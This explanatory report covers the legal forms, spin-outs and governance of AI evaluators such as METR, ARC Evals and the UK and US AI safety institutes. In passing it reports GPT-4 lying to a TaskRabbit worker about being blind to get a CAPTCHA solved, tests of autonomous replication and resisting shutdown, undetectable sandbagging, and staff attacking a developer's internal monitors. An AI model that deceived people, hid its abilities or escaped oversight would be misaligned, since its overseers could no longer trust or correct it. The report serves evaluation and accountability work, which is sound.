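# Spin-outs and Changes of Legal Form among AI Evaluators in the US and UK

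## The legal forms an AI evaluator can take

AI evaluators are organisations that test what AI models can do and what risks they pose, and report the results. Some are charities, some are companies, and the British and American governments each run one. Since 2021 many evaluators have split from a parent body (a spin-out), moved their work into a new legal entity (a reincorporation), or received a new name and remit from a government. An evaluator's legal form determines who can appoint its leaders, take its profits or shut it down. It is harder to establish whether a change of form also changes the testing or how much outsiders trust it.

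Evaluators set a model tasks with known answers (benchmarks), try to provoke it into harmful behaviour (red-teaming), or probe the developer's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm a developer's safety claims, add an independent method and supplement the developer's own expertise.

An evaluator's work depends on how much access a developer gives it to models, internal information and staff. Anyone can test a released chatbot through its public interface, but testing a model before release requires the developer's permission, and some questions can't be answered through a chat window alone. For instance, outsiders have difficulty telling whether a model is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its ability during a test). The Future of Life Institute (2026) recounts that METR, an American nonprofit evaluator, warned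 after its preliminary tests of OpenAI's o3 that its methods could not rule out sandbagging and that it had only partial information about the model. Such limits seem to be normal. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), outside evaluators typically get limited model access, technical information and time.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. American law has barely changed this. Of the five state laws on independent AI verification that the paper lists as enacted by October 2026, only Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent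 audits, starting in 2028. California's SB 813 lets organisations apply for an official designation as verifiers, but no developer has to hire one.

### Bodies without owners

Many evaluators begin as sponsored projects. An established charity, the fiscal sponsor, receives the donations, signs the contracts and employs the staff, while the founders direct the research. Legally, the project is usually part of the sponsor. The arrangement lets a small group start work before it has a board, a payroll or charitable status of its own. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, worked this way under the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative until 2024, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency* page, and then became an independent charity.

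The American charity form, 501(c)(3), is named after a section of the US tax code. Strictly speaking, it is a tax status, and the organization that holds it is usually a corporation formed under state law. METR's *Privacy Notice* gives its legal name as Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., a 501(c)(3) nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. Such a charity has no owners. It may take in more than it spends and pay its staff reasonable salaries, but it may not pass its earnings to the people who run it.

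The closest British counterpart is the company limited by guarantee. It has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, if the company fails. Such a company is not automatically a charity, and to become one it must have exclusively charitable purposes. An American charity can also use the form for a British branch. MATS, for example, has a UK company whose only member is the American charity, so a board in the United States controls the British company.

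### Companies with shareholders

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors and may receive the profits. In Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, directors may consider employees, customers or the public only so far as this serves the shareholders' financial interests, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. When directors sell control of the company, courts apply the Revlon standard, which requires a process reasonably designed to get shareholders the best price available. An evaluator with this form would have trouble turning down a generous offer from a developer whose models it tests.

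The public benefit corporation (PBC) loosens that rule, though it is still a for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit in the charter. The code doesn't specify how much weight each should get. This duty is easy to meet, because a decision satisfies it if the director is informed, has no personal stake in the matter, and makes a choice that at least some sensible person could approve.

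Outsiders can do little to enforce the balance. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve, who for a safety evaluator might be the general public. Only shareholders can sue over it, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Evaluators are mostly small private companies, so in practice only their founders, staff and investors have standing.

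The company likewise has to report only to its shareholders. At least every two years, it must give them a statement that sets out its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure them, facts on how far it has met them, and an assessment of its success. The company need not publish this statement or have a third party certify it, unless its charter or bylaws require it to. The status is also easy to drop. Cooley notes that in 2020 Delaware removed the requirement for a supermajority shareholder vote to become a PBC or stop being one.

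In July 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the first time on what directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) owe shareholders in a sale of control, in *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was short of cash, and its board accepted a rescue loan that the lenders could convert into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. Conversion could raise the lenders' holding from about 25% to about 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched enough for a better deal. The court dismissed the case. It held that the Revlon duty to seek the best price cannot apply to directors who must also balance other interests, and that the plaintiffs had challenged only the financial side of the decision. It left open whether a milder form of extra scrutiny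 might apply to such sales.

Under the ruling, the directors of an evaluator that is a PBC may put its mission first, but they don't have to. Suppose an AI developer offers $50 million for a PBC that tests its models, and a buyer with no stake in AI offers $40 million. The directors may take the lower bid to protect the evaluator's independence. They may also sell to the developer, and a shareholder who objects will probably lose if the directors have informed themselves and have no conflict of interest.

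### A unit inside a government department

A government can also run an evaluator inside an existing department without passing a law to create it. The US government's evaluator, which is part of the Commerce Department, takes this form. It has had three names: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced a bill to establish the centre in law with $20 million a year (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress had given it up to $10 million for that fiscal year.

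If no statute establishes such a unit, the executive can rearrange it without a vote in Congress. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre, and that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story. A statute could have fixed who appoints the head and whom the staff report to, though its drafters might have left those terms out.

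The table sets out who normally holds the main powers in each form. Charters and sponsorship agreements can shift the details.

| Form | Who appoints the leaders | Who may keep a surplus | Who can sue over how the leaders run it | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored project | The sponsor, often on the founders' advice | The sponsor, for the project's charitable purpose | The state attorney general, against the sponsor | The sponsor, within its agreement with the project |
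| 501(c)(3) charity | Its board, which often also chooses new board members | The charity itself | The state attorney general, or the charity's own directors | The board; what is left goes to another charity or public purpose |
| UK company limited by guarantee | Directors, whom the members can remove | Usually the company, since its articles tend to bar payments to members | The company, or a member on its behalf with a court's permission; charity regulators if it is a charity | The members, by a three-quarters vote |
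| Ordinary company | Directors, whom shareholders elect | Shareholders | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | The board and a majority of shareholders |
| Delaware PBC | Directors, whom shareholders elect | Shareholders | For the balancing duty, shareholders with at least 2% (or $2 million of listed shares, if less) | The board and a majority of shareholders |
| Unit without a statute | The minister or secretary in charge | Nobody; unspent money generally returns to the treasury | Claims go against the department or the government | The minister or secretary, or the legislature by refusing money |

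A founder can keep control of a company by holding most of its voting shares. A charity has no shares, so its founder stays in charge only as long as the board agrees. This is one reason a move from charity to company matters even when the staff and research agenda stay the same.

### Why a charity must receive fair value

An evaluator that begins as a charity and later becomes a company has to transfer its software, data and name to the new company. The Delaware Code bars a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging with a public benefit corporation (PBC). The new company can buy the assets instead, but the same people may be on both sides of the sale. If a charity's director uses their own company to buy its software for less than it is worth, the discount comes out of money that donors gave for a charitable purpose, often with tax relief.

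The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, treats the discount as an "excess benefit", which is the value of what the charity gives an insider minus the value of what it gets back. The IRS uses fair market value, the price a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree on if both knew the relevant facts and neither had to trade. *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, an IRS manual, defines insiders to include anyone who could exercise substantial influence over the charity in the five years before the deal, along with their close relatives. A company counts as an insider if such people hold more than 35% of its votes.

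Take an invented case. The chief executive of a charity that evaluates AI models founds a PBC and holds 60% of the votes in it. The charity owns testing software worth $2 million and sells it to the PBC for $0.5 million. The excess benefit is then

$2 million − $0.5 million = $1.5 million.

The PBC counts as an insider because of the chief executive's 60%. It owes a tax of 25% of the excess benefit, or $375,000, at the rates in the IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* guidance. It must also repay the charity the $1.5 million with interest. After two years at 4% interest, the repayment would be $1.5 million × 1.04², or about $1.62 million. If the charity agrees, the PBC can return the software as part of this payment, at its value on the day of the sale or the day of return, whichever is lower.

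If the PBC does not repay in time, it owes a second tax of 200% of the excess benefit, here $3 million. The deadline is when the IRS assesses the first tax or sends formal notice of it, whichever is sooner, though the IRS can cancel the second tax if the PBC repays within a further 90 days. The two taxes would total $3.375 million, more than twice what the PBC gained, and would go to the government, not the charity. Managers of the charity who knowingly and wilfully took part also owe 10% of the excess benefit. That would be $150,000 here, but the law caps it at $20,000 for each transaction, which is not much of a deterrent in a sale of this size.

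The IRS presumes that a charity's sale price is fair if people without a conflict of interest approved the sale beforehand, relied on suitable evidence such as an independent appraisal or competing bids, and recorded their reasons at the time. The IRS can overturn this presumption only with evidence strong enough to outweigh the appraisal or bids. Apollo Research (2026), which left its fiscal sponsor to become a PBC, reported hiring an outside valuation firm and buying its intellectual property at the assessed price.

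A deal can confer an improper private benefit even at fair market value, as the IRS noted in its commentary on the rules in the Federal Register (2008). The IRS can also propose to revoke a charity's tax exemption, whether or not it imposes the excise taxes, according to its *Excise tax on excess benefit transactions* page. These rules protect the charity's money but do not govern what the evaluator does afterwards, so a sale can satisfy all of them even if the new company turns to different work.

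### Legal form, money and contracts

An evaluator's legal form, its funding and its contract with the developer can each change while the others stay the same. People often use "nonprofit" as shorthand for "independent of the AI industry", which conflates the three.

A charity can take money or gifts in kind from a developer, and a PBC can be partly funded by grants. MATS, a charity, lists an $11.8 million donation from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in July 2025 and access to OpenAI's products, valued at an estimated $120,000, in March 2026. The kind of support can matter as much as the amount. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of who controls the resources behind evaluations, counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it lasts. It counts credits for a provider's services as only partly under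 the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them.

An evaluator's contract with a developer determines most of what happens in a given test. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which is about evaluators who work inside a developer, lists four matters that an agreement should cover: access rights, security and the handling of information, the evaluator's independence and conflicts of interest, and legal protection. Clear access rights make it harder for a developer to withdraw access partway through a test, once an evaluator has started to follow up a worrying result. Heavy control over an evaluator's notes or records can undermine its independence, or at least its appearance of independence. Many readers will care most about the redaction right, which allows a developer to remove material from a report before publication. A charity and an ordinary company could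 sign the same contract, and would then work under the same restrictions in that test.

### Mandate, access and credibility

So a change of legal form doesn't prove that anything else about an evaluator changed. Looking at its mandate, its access, and the credibility of its findings can help show whether something did. Some public evidence exists for all three, with the most on mandate and the least on credibility.

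An evaluator's mandate is the purpose stated in its charter, founding announcement or ministerial statement. This is the easiest to check because the documents are often public. A PBC's charter must name its public benefit. MATS publishes its bylaws, articles of incorporation and application for charitable status, so readers can compare the wording before and after an amendment. A government unit may have no document more binding than a press release. A change in which risks the evaluator tests for, or in who receives the results, is stronger evidence of a new mandate than a new name, which is weak evidence on its own. Broad wording can also hide a change, since a charter whose stated purpose is to make AI safe would cover both public testing and the sale of monitoring software.

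The best public evidence of an evaluator's access is its own account of its tests. A useful report states which version of the model the team tested, for how long, with what information, and whether it could look inside the model or only send it prompts. METR's remarks about o3 are an example. Adan and colleagues take their minimum from AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluation. Evaluators should have open-ended freedom to query the model, enough computing power and time, and freedom over scope, methods and the presentation of results. Ideally, they should also have access to the model's internals. Comparing reports from before and after a reincorporation against that list would show whether access improved, but not why. If a developer gave every evaluator more access in the same year, the new legal form probably had little to do with the change.

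An organisation can take part in an evaluation without having access to the models. Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents in 2025, wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Britain and Singapore led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models itself. In their study of twelve African evaluation projects, those that controlled the design of a test but not the infrastructure were never more than partially independent. The sample is small, and the researchers coded it from public documents, but the distinction between controlling design and controlling infrastructure applies equally to a Californian charity that designs its own tests and runs them on a developer's servers.

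Credibility is the trust that others place in an evaluator's findings, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. Public signs of it include whether the evaluator publishes results that embarrass a developer, whether it discloses its funding and any redaction right, whether other teams reproduce its findings, and whether governments or developers change their plans because of them. Kalkar and colleagues propose that reports separate what a model passed, what it failed and what the evaluator could not assess for lack of information. This helps readers judge the evaluator's work without assuming it is independent. An evaluator that never criticises a developer may have found nothing wrong, or it may fear losing access to the next model, and the published record will usually look the same in both cases.

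## 2021 to 2024: METR separates from the Alignment Research Center

METR, an American charity, began as a project inside another charity, the Alignment Research Center (ARC). When it left, nobody acquired shares, and its money stayed under the same tax rules. Its early history is therefore a fairly clean test of what an evaluator gains by separating from its parent organization without also becoming a company.

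### A theory group takes on testing

Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, left the company in January 2021 and founded ARC a few months later. ARC worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. At first Christiano was its only researcher. By early 2022 it had two, Christiano and Mark Xu, according to the job advertisement *ARC is hiring*.

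The Alignment Research Center's theorists worked mostly on paper. The center still describes its method as rejecting any algorithm for which it can imagine a plausible failure, which lets it discard most ideas without building them. Testing a company's newest model, by contrast, requires working code, a computing budget, and a company willing to give access to the model.

In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes to start a project of that kind, called ARC Evals. Her earlier work at OpenAI had included checking code-writing models for misalignment before release, according to METR's *Beth Barnes* page. By the end of the year ARC had eight employees and had spent $1.4 million, according to the charity database Intellispect.

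ARC acted much like a fiscal sponsor for ARC Evals, which Barnes ran. Unlike a typical sponsor, ARC also had its own research programme, and ARC Evals described itself as "largely siloed" from it. Donors could fund ARC Evals specifically. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, recommended a $220,000 grant for the project, according to Giving What We Can's *ARC Evals* page.

Christiano and Holden Karnofsky advised the project, and both sat on ARC's board. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving.

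### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

ARC Evals tested models for "autonomous replication", the ability to keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team reasoned that a model without this ability was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and that an experiment could test for it. The argument is reasonable for dangers that come from a model acting on its own. It applies less to people using a model to do harm, since a model that can't copy itself might still help someone plan an attack.

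In each test, the researchers gave the model a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and explained the tools it could use. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action. If the action was safe and legal, the researchers carried it out and returned the result, and the model proposed its next step. If an action could cause real harm, they simulated the outcome. For instance, when a model tried to email a target, they diverted the message to a colleague, who replied in the target's place. When a model failed, they made small changes to the instructions to see whether it would then succeed.

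Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave ARC access to several versions of it. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists tasks that ARC tested, including running a phishing attack on a particular person, setting up a language model on a new server, making sensible high-level plans, hiding traces on the current server, and hiring people online for simple jobs. ARC also looked at whether GPT-4, running in the cloud with a little money, could earn more, copy itself, and make itself harder to shut down.

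In the best-known episode, which came from the hiring task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could deceive someone to achieve a small goal. Replication would have required it to combine many such steps, and ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at that.

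This finding was limited by ARC's access, which did not allow the team to fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on the tasks in question). A model may fail a task only because it has had no practice with the tools, and a modest amount of extra training might fix that. The tests therefore showed what GPT-4 could do with simple prompting, which is a lower bound on its abilities, whereas a safety argument requires an upper bound.

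The team also never had access to the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, that version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, both of which were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities. It published this caveat when it released GPT-4, before those experiments had been done.

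The team tested Anthropic's Claude in the same period. ARC published its account of the GPT-4 and Claude tests on 17 March 2023, according to METR's *Research* page. In a fuller report that December, the researchers described four agents they had built by combining the two models with tools for taking actions and thinking out loud. They argued that standard benchmarks, which mostly pose short, self-contained questions, reveal little about what a model could do in the real world. But ARC Evals wrote in 2023 that it had not yet completed an evaluation it considered authoritative for any model.

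### Leaving ARC

METR's *Updates* page gives 19 September 2023 as the date of the plan to leave ARC. On 4 December ARC Evals announced that its "incubation period" was ending, that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit, and that its name was now METR.

The legal and financial move seems to have taken until spring 2024. According to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, which draws on METR's tax filing for 2024, METR took in $13,639,155 that year and spent $8,234,524. The difference, $5,404,631, equals what it held at the end of the year, so the new corporation must have started 2024 with nothing. Six of the people in the filing also drew pay from a related organisation, almost certainly ARC. Barnes received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from the related organisation. If her salary was steady, she spent between three and four months of the year on the related organisation's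 payroll.

ARC probably gave the new charity its starting capital too. The grants database Grantable lists a single ARC grant in 2024, of $4.5 million. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC* page lists the same amount as the largest grant METR has received. Neither database names the other party, but the match is hard to explain otherwise, and the sum would be about a third of METR's income that year. A charity can give money to another charity with a compatible purpose, so ARC did not need the valuation and sale that a move into a company requires.

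METR is a Delaware nonprofit corporation with 501(c)(3) status. The table compares the people who ran METR with those who had run ARC Evals. It draws on ARC's 2023 tax filing, as reproduced in the Siviq database, and on the ProPublica and Impala pages.

| | ARC Evals in 2023 | METR in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A project of ARC | A charity in its own right |
| Head | Beth Barnes, as project lead | Barnes, then Emma Abele from April |
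| Board | ARC's: Paul Christiano (chair), Daniel Dewey, Holden Karnofsky | Its own, including Adam Gleave, Abele, Barnes and Rajiv Dattani |
| Secretary and treasurer | Kyle Scott | Scott; Dattani also served as treasurer |

Abele had joined Barnes in March 2023 and helped set up the new charity, according to METR's *Emma Abele* page. When Abele became executive director in April 2024, Barnes became head of research. Abele went on leave in February 2025 but kept her board seat, and Barnes is again chief executive.

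The largest change was in who could overrule the head of the project. In 2023 ARC's board had that power, and none of its three members worked on ARC Evals day to day. After the split, the power belonged to METR's board, where METR's own executives held several seats. Gleave, who runs the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, was the only director in the filing with no staff role or pay. METR became independent of ARC, but its managers had fewer outsiders overseeing them than before. The two organizations also remained linked through Scott, who kept ARC's books in 2023, became an officer of METR, and was later ARC's treasurer as well.

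### What METR was set up to do

The stated mandate barely changed after the separation. In 2023 ARC Evals wrote that it assessed whether cutting-edge AI systems could pose "catastrophic risks to civilization". After the split, METR used almost the same sentence on its website, with "society" in place of "civilization", according to the EA Forum's page *METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)*.

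ARC Evals had considered writing safety standards that developers could adopt voluntarily, and perhaps certifying the companies that met them. If a model could replicate on its own, for example, the standards might have required its developer to protect it well against theft, monitor it closely, and show that it reliably behaved as the developer intended. The idea of voluntary standards continued in "responsible scaling policies", which the team described a week after announcing its plan to leave ARC. In such a policy, a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. METR says many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. METR did drop the idea of certification, which does not appear in its current account of its purpose. Certification would have meant passing or failing particular companies instead of letting each company judge itself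 against a template.

METR now describes its aim as finding out whether the companies that build the most capable AI agents are on course to lose control of them. This is wider than the 2023 mandate in that ARC Evals mostly asked what a model could do, while METR also asks whether a model might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice and stop it. In its mission statement, METR commits to publishing its evidence on both safeguards and capabilities.

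These changes came gradually, and mostly well after the split. In autumn 2024 METR still wrote in its *Head of People* advertisement that it tested whether models had the capability "to permanently disempower humanity". In January 2025 it argued that testing models just before release did not adequately manage their risks, because a model can be dangerous while its developer is still using it internally. Stronger models seem a likelier cause of the new emphasis than a new legal form, because what agents would choose to do inside a company mattered more once they could work there unsupervised for long stretches.

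### A denial of oversight

By 2024 many people thought METR audited the leading developers. That year METR wrote in a post, *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight of anyone. It described its tests as informal pilots or research collaborations.

The post gave three reasons. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements and was neither entitled nor required to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected its results to inform the decision to release a model. The team had also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and METR cited the limits OpenAI had described in its report on GPT-4.

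Of these, the agreements matter most for how much trust the early tests deserve. ARC published an account of the tests, but it would have needed the companies' permission to report anything alarming. Readers could not have known whether ARC had found nothing alarming or had been denied permission to report it. METR gave up some prestige by pointing this out, which makes the admission more believable.

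METR's *Head of Operations* advertisement from the same year is harder to reconcile with the post. In it, METR called itself a "trusted third party expert between the public, governments, and frontier AI labs". An organisation can hold that position without being an auditor, but the phrase would encourage the misunderstanding that the post was meant to correct.

METR said its first priority was the science of evaluation, which meant designing tests that governments, companies or other evaluators could run. OpenAI did something like this with GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it tried the model on a selection of METR's machine learning engineering tasks, and the model failed all ten trials. A developer that runs the tests itself avoids the access problems that ARC had, but outsiders must trust it to run them well. Ten trials is also a small sample. If they were independent,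 a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

METR was open to doing more evaluations itself under formal agreements with guaranteed access, though it had no such agreements at the time. It wrote that expanding this work would depend on whether governments required developers to give access, whether developers wanted to work with it, and whether it could hire enough people without neglecting its research.

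Barnes later said she thought developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's lack of staff. She was commenting in an online discussion where one participant had argued that Anthropic could not by itself make up for the shortage of respected outside organisations able to judge its safety work. Another had answered that Anthropic could at least share its models with METR before release, give it better access and let it publish its findings. Barnes conceded that METR could not promise thorough tests of every leading company's models at short notice, but she pointed out that some useful checks would take it little work, such as commenting on a company's evaluation plans or placing an employee inside the company to observe.

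Barnes's examples make this answer credible, although she had an interest in giving it because it puts most of the responsibility on the developers. A shortage of staff might explain why METR did not run a month of experiments on every new model, but it can't explain why a company would not let METR read its testing plan. Barnes also offered to have METR publicly take the blame whenever a test did not happen because METR lacked capacity.

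### The ties to Anthropic

A different objection concerned the people connected to METR. On the EA Forum, a site associated with the effective altruism movement, a commenter asked whether METR was meant to be the "independent, external organization" that would evaluate Anthropic's models, and who sat on its board. The commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had apparently recommended $1,515,000 for ARC in 2022, when Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to another comment in the discussion, METR could not accurately be called independent, but no other candidate was better placed.

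The grants were equal to about a third of ARC's income in 2022. There was also a more direct connection than the one the commenter drew, because Karnofsky advised the evaluation team and sat on the board of the charity that employed it while the team was testing Claude. The spouse of an Anthropic founder therefore had some formal authority over the people evaluating Anthropic's model, which an auditor of company accounts could hardly accept.

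Nothing in the public record suggests that these ties altered a result. ARC reported similar limits for both companies' models, and the team also had links to OpenAI, where Barnes and Christiano had both worked. But the record could not show much either way, because the early tests were informal and confidential. The models were also too weak to produce an awkward finding, so nobody learned whether the team would have published one about Anthropic.

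The split dealt with part of the problem. METR's 2024 filing does not list Karnofsky as a director or officer, and ARC no longer has any say over METR's staff. METR now has a conflict-of-interest policy, promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove, and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Such rules cannot address friendships and shared histories. The field was small in 2023, and most people qualified to test a frontier model had worked with, or taken money from, someone close to a developer.

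### Did access improve?

METR's access to models seems to have changed little after the split. ARC Evals already had non-public access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023. Months after becoming METR, the team still had no formal agreement with any developer. METR's *Sitemap* for 2024 shows that the team published evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview that year and called both "preliminary".

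METR did later get much deeper access. It published its first outside review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, almost two years after the change of name. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, which was close to the arrangement Barnes had suggested. The new legal form is unlikely to have led to this access, because the delay was so long and ARC was already a charity that could sign contracts. A developer willing to give this access could have given it to ARC's staff.

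The separation may still have helped indirectly. METR could write its own rules on conflicts of interest and choose its own donors, and developers could work with it without also dealing with a group of theorists. The separation also kept METR apart from Christiano's later career. He became technical lead at the US government's AI evaluator, and has since returned to run ARC while still advising that body. If the team had stayed at ARC, the head of its parent charity would now also be advising a government body that tests the same companies' models.

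## 2023 to 2024: The British and American governments set up their own evaluators

On 7 September 2023, the British government named ARC Evals as a partner in its testing programme. Twelve days later, ARC Evals announced its plan to leave the Alignment Research Center. By early November, Britain and the United States had each announced a permanent state evaluator. A government can offer things a charity like METR can't, such as classified knowledge of weapons. But neither government gave its evaluator the legal power to demand a model, so both had to ask developers for access, much as METR did.

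### From Taskforce to institute

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, named after the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce, which had an initial £100 million. Ministers copied the design of the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, and Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to the UK government.

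The Taskforce sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had about 1,500 civil servants. When Hogarth arrived, the department's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the team had over 50 years of combined frontier AI experience, according to its first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). A few senior hires can quickly raise that total, which makes it a flattering measure, but the team's expertise had grown. The report also announced the body's new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

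The Taskforce was legally an ordinary part of DSIT, though Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". The department's most senior official answered for the Taskforce's spending, ministers answered to Parliament for its work, and the Treasury controlled its money as it did the rest of the department's. Staff had to follow DSIT's policy on conflicts of interest and the standard rules on jobs officials take after leaving.

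On 2 November 2023, the last day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities. DSIT kept both as policy work and gave the institute only the safety research and evaluations, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The people testing AI no longer belonged to a body that also promoted it. Both groups still worked for the same secretary of state, however, and DSIT wrote that the institute would "pave the way for increased adoption" by making advanced AI safer.

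That remark comes from DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper, which gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The scope was very wide. In the press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government promised to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. DSIT listed four areas for early tests:

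- help that a model could give to criminals or attackers, for example in hacking or biology
- effects on society, including biased outputs and damage to democracy
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The institute did some of the promised work on bias at first. Its researchers showed summit delegates that a model gave less ambitious advice when the conversation hinted that the user was working class. In February 2024 the institute still had a research programme on societal impacts, but *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) described it as the study of what people use AI for and how using it affects them, without mentioning bias. The institute's joint tests with the Americans later that year did not cover societal harms. Its published testing thus leaned towards security well before the government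 renamed the institute in 2025.

### What the lack of a statute meant

Parliament passed no law to create the institute. DSIT said the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any AI system safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers could change its remit by announcement, as they had just done with the Taskforce's. They promised to fund it at the 2024–25 level every year to the end of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money.

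Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, gave MPs three reasons for having a state evaluator: companies were rushing to market, they should not be "marking their own homework", and the science of evaluation was young enough to need public money. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, added that private companies do not know enough about the most extreme cyber and biological threats to test for them adequately. Mian's first two reasons also support giving the evaluator legal powers, since a company in a hurry might decline testing.

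*Oral evidence* (2023) records Mian and Clifford's session with the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, but the government had left the bill out of the legislative programme announced the day before the session. The chair, Greg Clark, pointed out that Parliament would have no other chance to legislate until 2025. Mian replied that existing regulators seemed to have the powers they needed. When Clark asked whether the Electoral Commission could act against deepfakes, Mian did not know.

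The case for starting without a statute was that an institute that waited for an act of Parliament would have missed the much more powerful models Clifford expected developers to release in 2024. That case weakened as time passed. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation" of the companies that build the most powerful models, but that November the institute still had no statutory footing (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). In a written answer to Parliament in July 2025, Feryal Clark, a technology minister, was still promising a bill (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

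### The American institute

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, a day before the British launch. It was to be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. President Biden decided to create the institute to help carry out the department's new responsibilities under an executive order on AI that he had just signed. Congress did not vote on the institute's creation, and a later president could revoke the order.

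The American institute's first mandate was mostly about standards. According to the US Department of Commerce (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing of AI models" and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also provide environments where researchers could test for emerging risks and known harms. This suited NIST, which mostly writes standards that others apply, whereas the British had begun with a team of testers. A former official of the institute told Lawfare that its first staff built up the mandate over time, and that it came to include testing models before release.

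NIST invited outside organisations to join a consortium supporting the institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at Bletchley that she would "almost certainly be calling on many of you" to take part, according to Rappler, and that the private sector had to step up. The consortium was a cheap way for the government to get expertise it lacked, and it gave developers a chance to influence the standards by which others would later judge their models.

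The American institute started slowly. Raimondo did not name its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, and its chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, until February 2024. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British institute's budget at about ten times the American one's and described the American offices as mouldy. Mian had told MPs that the £100 million covered two financial years, so if the American figure was for one year, the ratio was nearer five to one. Even so, the United States was spending far less than Britain on testing AI developers, though it had most of the leading ones.

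### Asking for the models

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street, and each agreed to let the British government see new models before release. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the deal in June as "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", and officials then had to work out what that access would involve.

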